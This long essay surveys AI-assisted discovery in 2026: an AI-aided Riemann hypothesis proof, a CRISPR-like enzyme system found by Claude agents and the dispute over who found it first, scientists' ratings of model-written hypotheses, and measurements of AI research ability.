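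In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), disagrees with Conrad, although he also tells his students that understanding is the goal. In the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, so nobody needed to separate proof from understanding, but now the two can come at different times. Calegari asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash, and ends his post with "Now the work on RH can begin."

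Calegari also compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book off the shelf in the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books. A reader objected that this made Alpöge sound passive. Calegari agreed and admitted that he does not know how to judge the achievement. The objection seems right, since such a library contains vastly more wrong proofs than right ones, so the difficulty lies in finding a right one.

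Another reader pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long, even though nobody understands all of it. This answers Conrad only in part, because the specialists who wrote the classification understood their own pieces, while parts of the Riemann proof had no human expert when Alpöge released it.

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Volunteers combined Alpöge's archive with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, which says that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.78 n ln ln n. They needed only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the hundreds of other results that had assumed the hypothesis also need only its statement.

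Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years. A community project to rewrite OpenAI's papers is likewise based on the assumption that explanation can come after the proof. Nearly everyone in this argument thinks understanding has some value. They disagree largely about whether people will still do the explaining once the truth of a result is no longer in question. Thurston's experience with foliations is a reason to doubt that they will.

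### Twelve days of explaining

The early signs for the Riemann proof are better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. It proves the same five theorems and passed the same kinds of checks, which confirms Alpöge's guess that most of his code was unnecessary. Although the proof he released was too long to read, a readable version may come soon.

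The shorter code still runs to 76,000 lines of Lean and does not explain the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that follows Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide, but it does not derive the crucial arithmetic bound either.

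Both gaps are in step 1. Within twelve days of the release, people had made the analysis readable, but not yet the arithmetic, which contains the theta lifts. If Claude had an insight that specialists lacked, it is most likely in the arithmetic, which they cannot yet explain. Nobody can say how original that part is until someone works through it in detail, as specialists did for the 3SUM algorithm.

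Proofs can be at very different stages of this process. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which exists both in readable form and in Lean, came first, and the Riemann proof came last.

A proof's written and formal versions may not match. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A reader could study a written proof like that closely and come to understand an argument that no computer had checked. Anyone who writes a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis will have to make sure that it matches the formal one.

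Mathematicians have remained interested in the proof so far. When the Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about it on 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into the department's main lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But the most famous problem in mathematics would have drawn a large audience in any case. Most of OpenAI's October results have no such audience, so Thurston's worry applies much more to them.

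### Solving problems and building theories

Most mathematicians both solve problems that somebody has already stated and build theories, but some mainly do one or the other. A theory in this sense is a set of definitions and general results that makes many problems easier, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

Mathematicians have proved the finite-field version of the Riemann hypothesis in both styles. In the 1940s André Weil proved it for curves, rebuilding much of the foundations of algebraic geometry to do so. To extend his result to higher dimensions, Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators developed étale cohomology, which number theorists now use for many other purposes. Stepanov later reached results of the same kind with little more than cleverly chosen polynomials. His route to the theorem is easier, but Weil's gave mathematicians far more ideas and tools to use on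 other problems.

Alpöge and Claude began on Stepanov's side, but their proof relies heavily on theories that people had built. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can use theories, including ones that its human partner has not mastered.

There is much less evidence that models can build theories. The best candidate for a theory in this proof is the long chain of theta lifts. The method covers every Dirichlet L-function as well as the zeta function, and Alpöge expects it to extend further. But nobody has yet published a use of the chain on an unrelated problem, and simplification may show that the proof never needed it. Two days after the release, Marcus said that the result had produced no general lessons about how to do mathematics, which was true but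 very early to judge. The strange code in the Unique Games proof is also a new object that a model made to solve one problem. Both could grow into theories if people or other models find more uses for them.

Training may explain part of the imbalance. Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers, and a proof of a stated problem can be marked right or wrong. Lean can check every theorem in a new theory, but not whether the definitions were worth making. Mathematicians find that out by using the definitions, and they took decades to see how much Weil's programme was worth.

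## The enzyme system found by Claude agents

A computer can check a proof, but most claims in biology have to be tested by experiment. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a "Claude-led discovery". Five weeks later the company still did not know what the system does. A researcher who did his doctorate in Copenhagen says he had already found it.

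### From odd repeats to gene editing

CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against phages, the viruses that infect them. Part of the bacterium's DNA, the CRISPR array, consists of one short sequence repeated many times, with a different short sequence in each gap. The sequences in the gaps are copies of DNA from phages that attacked the cell's ancestors. The cell copies the array into RNA and cuts the RNA into short pieces, each carrying one of the stored sequences. A protein picks up a piece and cuts any DNA that matches it. Researchers edit genes by giving the protein RNA designed to match the place they want to cut.

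Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) uses CRISPR as an example of a great discovery that began when a scientist noticed something odd. That is accurate, but it took 25 years to get from the odd observation to the tool. Biologists published the CRISPR repeats in 1987 without knowing what they were for, proved in 2007 that they protect bacteria, and found a way in 2012 to aim the Cas9 protein at any chosen sequence.

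### How people search genomes

Biologists have sequenced DNA from soil, seawater and animal guts, much of it from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Databases of such sequences double about every four years, according to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in Anthropic's paper on the enzyme system, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

A biologist looking for a new system usually starts with a protein from a known one and collects its relatives from the database. She then examines the genes on either side of each relative, because in bacteria and phages, genes that work together often sit together. A program sorts the results by features chosen in advance. It misses anything unusual that those features don't cover, so experts also review the results, but they can't review billions of sequences.

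Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT ran a search like this without agents, using a language model trained on proteins to sort distant relatives into groups. One group stood out, the McGovern Institute reports, because its genes came with regularly spaced repeats like those of CRISPR. The team found more than 20,000 proteins of this kind, mostly in phages. The team also found that the repeats hold RNA guides and that researchers can reprogram the system to target any DNA sequence, according to MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* (2025).

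### What the agents did and what people chose

Yoon and colleagues chose to search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. These were a promising target because in bacteria they often work with a partner protein and with RNA from the same stretch of DNA. The researchers also selected the database, which groups proteins into 1.9 billion clusters, and built the software that ran the agents. 张 (2026), in *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, reports that their prompt asked Claude to search the database for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases.

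The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives the details:

1. For each task, one agent made a plan and carried it out, and a second reviewed the work. Agents could open new tasks as they went. In all there were 949 sessions of a model called Claude Mythos 5, averaging about 227,000 tokens each.
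2. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases.
3. They scored 3,564 families of proteins as possible partners.
4. They wrote 19 reports for people to read.

One agent made the finding during a detour, while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The enzyme belongs to a jumbo phage, a virus with a genome more than 200,000 letters long. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

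Language models can easily detect repetition because repeated text is easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues trace the agent's behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the new parts were the array and a partner gene beside it. A specialist who looked at the same stretch of DNA could probably have spotted the array, perhaps with an ordinary repeat-finding program, so the method was routine expert work. But nobody had told the agent to read that stretch, and a standard search would not have flagged it.

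Outside scientists emphasise different parts of this work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" very well when specialists direct them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed that an agent, given a broad direction, had used its own judgment about what mattered. Both descriptions seem fair, since people chose an area where a discovery was likely and the agents decided where in it to look.

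### What the laboratory has shown

An ART array has between 3 and 21 units, each about 200 letters long, roughly three times the length of a typical CRISPR unit. It has none of the cas genes that accompany CRISPR arrays and encode their proteins. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the phage probably uses them.

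The researchers have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it does anything with these RNAs, and nobody has shown that ART edits genes. Anthropic hopes that it might because only a handful of known systems share its features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to run experiments, but the sample is small. The 28 October version of Anthropic's post, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), still describes the function as unknown.

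In a 2024 study, Stephen Tang and colleagues examined another bacterial reverse transcriptase, whose gene sits beside a stretch of non-coding DNA (DNA without instructions for a protein). According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, they first showed that the enzyme binds RNA from that stretch and copies it into DNA. They then infected the bacteria with a phage and saw the amount of copied DNA rise. Sequencing showed that the copies consisted of one 120-letter unit repeated many times, so the enzyme was apparently going around the same template repeatedly. The joined repeats form a gene that does not exist in the bacterium's own genome and that stops the infected cell from growing. This would have been very hard to guess from the sequence alone.

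Similar work on ART would have to establish which RNAs, if any, the enzyme copies and how deleting the array or the partner gene affects an infection.

### The Copenhagen claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre used Claude extensively while finishing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. His private Claude account held material that he had not yet published, such as dissertation drafts and his studies of these systems. His team says it has studied the same structures since 2022, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Hunt (2026), in CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes him as saying, "It is essentially the same finding."

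Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he could not prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied much more on earlier knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to a New York Times story that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company did not respond when CNN later asked for comment.

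If Anthropic's reply is correct, the agents did not get the finding from Mestre's chats. They could then quite plausibly have made it independently, because the enzyme was already known and anyone who looked closely at its surroundings might have seen the array. Talks or conversations could also have influenced the people who designed the search, though nobody has produced evidence of that.

This dispute depends on work that outsiders have not seen, whereas the disputes over credit in mathematics mostly concern published papers. If Mestre is right about the dates, he is in the position of Scheele, who had produced oxygen but not published. The agents' finding would then be new to them and to readers of the literature, but someone else would have made it first.

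### Records that could settle it

Several records could help to distinguish an independent discovery from leakage, in which the finding reached the model through somebody's unpublished work.

- **The prompt**, with its earlier drafts and any earlier runs. If a draft mentioned repeats or jumbo phages, people had supplied part of the answer.
- **The session logs**, including every search and every page the agents opened. Yoon and colleagues say that the transcripts show Claude identifying ART directly from its DNA.
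- **The training data for Mythos 5**, and its cutoff. Investigators could search it for distinctive phrases from Mestre's drafts. They would also want any biology examples that Anthropic's own scientists wrote, because the company says a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments.
- **The access records and privacy settings of Mestre's account.** These would show whether any employee opened his chats and whether he had allowed Anthropic to train on them.
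- **Mestre's dated drafts and analyses.** They would show whether he had really found the same thing, and when.

The session logs may not fully explain why the agent looked where it did, because they record only what it wrote. If a description of ART had been in its training data, the agent might have been more likely to stop at the right enzyme, and could still have written that it saw the repeats by eye. The signals that respond to repeated DNA make the simpler explanation, that it noticed the repeats, credible, but they do not rule out the influence of training data.

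Outsiders with the same prompt and database could also run their own test by giving both to another company's model, or to an older one that finished training before Mestre began using Claude. If that model found ART, leakage would not be needed to explain Anthropic's result. A failure would prove little, because a weaker model might miss the array and even a strong one might not happen to look there.

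### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

A similar argument broke out in 2025 over Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language models that generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had spent years on a puzzle about pieces of DNA in bacteria that hijack phages to spread. A phage particle has a head, which holds the DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects it. Some of these pieces carry instructions for heads but not for tails, as The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains. Without a tail they should be unable to enter new bacteria, yet they are found in many bacterial species.

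The Imperial team's experiments showed that they take tails from different phages, and so can enter whatever bacteria those phages infect. The team had held back the result because a patent was pending. According to Horizons' *Large language models*, the team gave the co-scientist the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Two days later, the system returned several hypotheses with the right one at the top. A BBC report quoted on Slashdot said that the team had not shared its hypothesis with anyone. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

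New Scientist then reported that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper by the same team about how these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. When they wrote it, the researchers thought the tails could come only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the DNA could also use tails floating outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine. The writer David Gerard, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), was more critical, saying the system had been given a paper "with the Answer In It".

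Gerard's version slightly overstates the case, because the 2023 paper didn't contain the last step, which its authors had needed more experiments to find. But the system had access to the key idea, like Boden's twelve-year-old after a hint from an adult. New Scientist suggested that the system may have succeeded because it missed the apparent limitation that had held the humans back. If so, it is hard to tell whether the system had an insight or was just lucky to overlook the limitation.

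The other hypotheses may be better evidence, since the team did not already have answers to compare them with. *Sparks of original thought* quotes Penadés as saying that his team had never thought of one of them and had started working on it. The researchers' own account, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, assesses the five highest-ranked hypotheses and reports that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

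*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, is the main paper on the system and appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. In an accompanying article, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine saw it as part of a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step", according to Clinical Laboratory International. In the bacterial case, by contrast, the experiments were finished before anyone asked the model.

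The Imperial researchers knew what they had typed in, so journalists could find the overlap by reading one old paper. With ART, the suspected leak is through training data and private accounts, most of which only Anthropic can inspect. Both disputes began with results that someone had kept unpublished, which is common in biology because experiments take years and patents require secrecy. A literature search is therefore limited evidence of novelty in biology.

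### Why biology has no Lean

Some biological claims are fairly easy to test. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a target, and a laboratory can measure whether it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes how Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates, and how two outside laboratories then tested its designs. Researchers who predict protein shapes can likewise compare their predictions with measured structures that are not yet published.

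These tests work because people know in advance what to measure. A theorem also comes with an exact statement, and Lean can check whether a proof establishes it. Nobody can write such a statement for ART, because "What does this system do?" is an open-ended question. An experiment can test only one possible answer at a time, in one organism and under one set of conditions. If the enzyme did nothing in a test tube, the hypothesis might be wrong, or the enzyme might need the partner protein, a live infection or a different temperature. The result wouldn't show which. Lean can also reject a flawed proof of a true theorem, but it identifies the step that failed.

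Even long study may not settle a question about function. *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*, from Anthropic, gives the example of metformin, a widely prescribed diabetes drug whose main target in the body is still uncertain after decades of use. Experiments can also be poor models of what researchers want to understand. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, a team asked Google's co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, but existing laboratory models do not accurately reproduce how the disease develops in people.

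Anthropic acknowledged in August, in *Claude accelerates protein design*, that most recent AI discoveries had come in areas where checking is relatively fast. Slow checking also limits how much a faster search can help. If a laboratory team needed three months to test each of the agents' 19 reports, it would take almost five years to test the results of a search that lasted less than a day. Even three months per report is optimistic if the aim is to learn what a system does.

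## Scientists rate hypotheses written by models

When a search takes a day and testing its results takes years, somebody has to choose what to test first. The obvious way is to ask experts in the field which ideas look good. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this on a very large scale in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses about puzzles from scientists' own papers, then asked those scientists what they thought of the hypotheses.

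### Five hypotheses per author

The team started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from after 2023. About two thirds were in biology and a fifth in medicine, with the rest in social science and chemistry. It left out the main preprint server for mathematics, physics and computing, whose papers are common in training data. The procedure had four steps:

1. OpenAI's o3-mini read each paper and extracted the puzzle, some background facts and the authors' own hypotheses.
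2. A filter discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to those hypotheses. Two people later checked 300 examples, and judged that 92 and 82 percent of them gave no hint of the authors' answer.
3. Each of the 26 models saw only the puzzle and background, and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.
4. One author of each paper received five of the models' hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible. The author rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue it.

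The team invited 112,101 scientists, of whom only 6 percent (6,749) took part. After removing careless and incomplete answers, it had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Those who answered resembled those who didn't in age, output, citations and past work with AI, but the team couldn't compare the two groups' opinions of AI. Some scientists clearly felt strongly, since they replied to the invitation with inappropriate messages or with praise and offers to collaborate.

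### Predicting that nothing will happen

Most hypotheses predict an effect, such as a drug shrinking tumours, while a null hypothesis predicts none. Statistical tests pair every hypothesis with a null as a formality, but Bao and colleagues counted only the cases where the researcher actually predicted no effect.

One of their examples, from political science, concerns how the mix of political content in people's social media feeds over about six months affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The paper's hypothesis was that it would have no effect, because dislike of the other party comes from stable identities. None of the 26 models predicted this. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce the dislike, and OpenAI's o3 predicted that it would reduce it in weak partisans and increase it in strong ones.

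Authors proposed a null as their hypothesis in 0.8 percent of papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4 percent. When the authors had proposed a null, the chance that at least one model would too was about five times higher than usual, but in 90.6 percent of those cases no model did.

The gap is only a few null hypotheses per thousand papers, and human scientists hardly ever propose them either. Part of the gap may come from the instructions to propose "publishable, novel" hypotheses, since null results are harder to publish. But the gap persisted when the models had fuller background or web search, and for journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint.

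Bao and colleagues suspect that training data makes models less likely to propose that an effect doesn't exist. Scientists often don't publish failed experiments, so models read far more about effects that exist than about effects that don't. The later stage of training that makes models agreeable may also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. After that stage, two small models proposed 71 and 91 percent fewer null hypotheses than before it, while a third proposed slightly more.

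The shortage matters because a failed search for an effect is often weak evidence that the effect is absent, since it may have been too small for the study to detect. A researcher who predicts an absence from the start can make the study large enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter. Scientists do sometimes find absences while looking for effects, as Albert Michelson and Edward Morley did in 1887 when they failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

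Models can disprove a claim when given the problem, as OpenAI's model did with its counterexamples in October. The survey covers what models propose when the question is open, and all the models in it date from 2025 or earlier.

The team also looked for signs of the same tendency in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts without a null statement had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows which authors used AI.

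Ordinary chat models tended to write similar hypotheses, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered about as wide a range as the human authors.

### Which ideas scientists would pursue

The scientists were cautious too, and gave more weight to probability than to novelty. Among hypotheses rated by the same person, each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more probable and feasible but less novel.

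A scientist choosing from a list of model ideas will therefore tend to pick the safe and familiar ones. Bao and colleagues think this may help explain why research that uses AI seems to be narrowing, even though reasoning models propose a wide range of ideas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for resisting this tendency by keeping some likely and some unlikely hypotheses, because a likely hypothesis can be unimportant and an unlikely one transformative.

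Senior scientists were slightly less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, although they rated them no lower. Scientists at the top of their field's citation ranking were 0.16 points less willing than those at the bottom, a difference of less than a tenth of the typical spread in the answers. Most of the effect came from social science, where the difference was about half a point.

Social scientists also gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though not by much. Bao and colleagues suggest this may be because the social sciences contain more competing theories, so a hypothesis that makes sense in one tradition may look wrong to someone from another.

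### What authors can judge

Authors are well placed to judge some things about a rival to their own hypothesis. They know which experiments are practical and what other laboratories have tried without success, much of which is never published. Because they had already written the paper, they sometimes also had data relevant to the rival hypothesis.

This makes their preference for familiar ideas hard to interpret. An author who thinks a hypothesis like her own is probably true may be biased, or she may know that her own held up when she tested it, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

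Authors also have a stake in their own explanation, and everyone in the survey knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which could have raised or lowered the ratings. They did not rate their own hypotheses on the same scales, so we can't tell from the survey whether the models' hypotheses were better or worse than theirs.

Novelty is the hardest rating to interpret. If a model independently reached the same new idea as the author rating it, that would be excellent evidence of the model's ability, but she would probably rate the idea low for novelty because she had already had it.

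An idea can also get a high mark too easily. The survey defined novelty by comparison with the short background text, not with everything ever published. In an example from its instructions, about city pupils who do badly in science, one hypothesis was that dense urban surroundings train the brain for fast responses and weaken its "slow-reasoning circuits". This counted as more novel than blaming large classes because the background had already mentioned class size. A hypothesis could be novel in this sense and still be false, or have been published years ago.

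### The same ideas before and after testing

Two earlier studies show how misleading novelty ratings can be. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) blindly compared ideas from models and people. They paid 49 specialists in language processing $300 each to write up an idea for prompting language models better, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small test, experts could not reliably tell which of the rewritten ideas came from people.

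The 79 reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The human ideas were not their writers' best, since most writers thought up their idea on the spot and on average placed it in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement by the same measure was 66 and 72 percent for papers at two machine learning conferences, where reviewers could see results.

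In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones, randomly assigned, one per researcher. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
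|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell by one to two points on every measure, significantly more than scores for the human ideas did. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, the difference could be due to chance.

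A small part of the drop came from cost-cutting. Six of the model's ideas called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result. The bigger reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to imagine the experiments and often assumed they would work. Reviewers who read a paper could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, that it needed too much computing, or that obvious comparisons were missing.

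The fall in the novelty score is odd, since testing an idea doesn't change how new it is. Perhaps the first reviewers gave some ideas higher novelty scores because they seemed promising. Or perhaps unfamiliar wording made ordinary methods sound new until someone had to program them.

Both studies covered one narrow kind of research and used a model from 2024, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to today's models. A fair test of newer models would have to repeat the part that took researchers more than 4,000 hours.

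### Asking a model instead

Because expert time is scarce, people who build AI research systems often use a model to judge ideas. The simplest method is to have the model score each idea against a list of criteria. Another is to have it pick the better of two ideas, as Si and colleagues' agent did in 2024. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked those in a five-round tournament like the ones used in chess. Given one accepted and one rejected conference submission, the ranker picked the accepted one 71 percent of the time. When it sorted the study's own ideas into better and worse, it matched the human reviewers only 53 percent of the time.

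Some systems grade their own hypotheses. *SciNets* (2026) describes a system that builds hypotheses by connecting findings across papers. The system's model gave its own hypotheses average novelty scores between 0.78 and 0.89 out of 1 on six research questions. No human checked these scores, and the paper warns against treating them as objective.

Bao and colleagues compared the scores of three judge models with 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. Telling the models to use the extremes of the scale barely helped. The models therefore also rarely reject ideas when they act as judges, which makes them of little use as a filter for a laboratory that can run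 only three experiments.

Two of the judges also scored models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The scores were 7.30 to 6.20 from DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores alone don't prove the judges wrong, because the survey had no expert ratings of the authors' hypotheses, and the human reviewers in 2024 had also found model ideas more novel.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested model judges directly against experts, and with newer models. They used a model to reconstruct the research questions behind 746 computer science papers. They gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work each paper built on and had it write five research questions. For 50 of the papers, two experts and two judge models decided whether GPT-5.5's best question or the reconstructed one was less obvious.

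| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow, often a small tweak to one earlier paper. When asked, both judge models rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in more than 80 percent of cases, but they didn't count narrowness against novelty. When Sinhahajari and colleagues rewrote the instructions to get broader questions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Gemini judge gave its questions lower novelty scores.

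The comparison put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, though. The papers came from the most cited tenth of their subfields, and the model that reconstructed the authors' questions worked from the finished papers, which made good questions easier to write because the answers were already known. The two experts also agreed with each other in only 60 percent of cases.

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, using a collection of 1,381 machine learning ideas that experts had scored from 1 to 5 for novelty. The models named most of the same overlaps and differences with earlier work as the experts did, but they gave nearly every idea a middling score. Five of the six never correctly identified an idea from the lowest or highest novelty category.

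Some of the missing judgment may be present in the models' internal activity. Schopf and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity at the end of reasoning in several open models. It beat the best alternative method by an average of 22 percent but was still far from reliable. Model-written reviews of whole papers have a related weakness. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that they dwell on technical soundness and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

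Training on experts' opinions helps more. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on their survey, then gave it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. In biology, it picked the one the scientist found more novel 69 percent of the time. Independent reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better about 61 percent of the time. This comparison may overstate the model's ability, because its prompt included the scientist's own hypothesis. Scientists find an idea less novel the more it resembles their own, so the model could have scored well partly by measuring how closely each hypothesis resembled the scientist's.

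### Seeming new and proving useful

A model that predicted expert ratings perfectly would still reproduce the faults in those ratings. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes the stricter test of recording everything the machine contributed to an unsolved problem and then checking the result by independent experiment or proof. For most of the hypotheses in the survey, this would require the kind of laboratory work that Anthropic's enzyme system still needs.

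Ratings could still be worth collecting if highly rated ideas did better when tested, because they would then help scientists choose which experiments to run first. In Si and colleagues' 43 projects, the scores before and after the experiments were mostly only weakly related. Among the 24 model ideas, those that excited reviewers most before the experiments tended to excite them less afterward.

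## Carrying out research and choosing what to research

A research project can disappoint because the idea was bad or because a good idea was poorly carried out. When researchers spent 100 hours each testing ideas that reviewers had rated, some ideas turned out to be weak, and a few did worse because the researchers cut costs. The two causes are also hard to separate when an agent chooses its own question and runs the whole project, so *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of agents on open research problems, has a scientist supply the direction.

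AI research is a convenient field for studying execution and research judgment separately, because its experiments run on computers and an agent can do nearly all of the work. Execution means writing the code, running the experiments and measuring the results. Research judgment is skill in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to abandon an approach. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that models are already superhuman at parts of execution and are getting better at judgment. Its evidence includes three measurements made inside the company.

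### Making training code faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

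In a footnote, Anthropic warns readers not to give the figure of 52 too much weight, since the size of a speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The figure does not mean that Anthropic now trains its own models 52 times faster. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* points out that the test runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), while frontier models train on specialised chips. The 4-fold speedup is what a person achieves in a working day or less, not the most a person could achieve.

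The comparison between models is sounder, because they all started from the same code. Their results rose from slightly below the human mark to far above it in under a year. But Anthropic had fixed both the goal and the measure of success, so the results reflect almost only execution.

### Closing a gap of known size

The second measurement required more initiative. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do.

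Progress had a simple score. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60 percent correct and the ceiling is 80 percent. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23 percent of the gap, which would be a score of 64.6 percent in this example. The agents recovered 97 percent of the gap, which would be 79.4 percent. Together, the agents used about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of work. Two people work perhaps 80 hours in a normal week, so the agents had about ten times as long, though probably at a similar cost.

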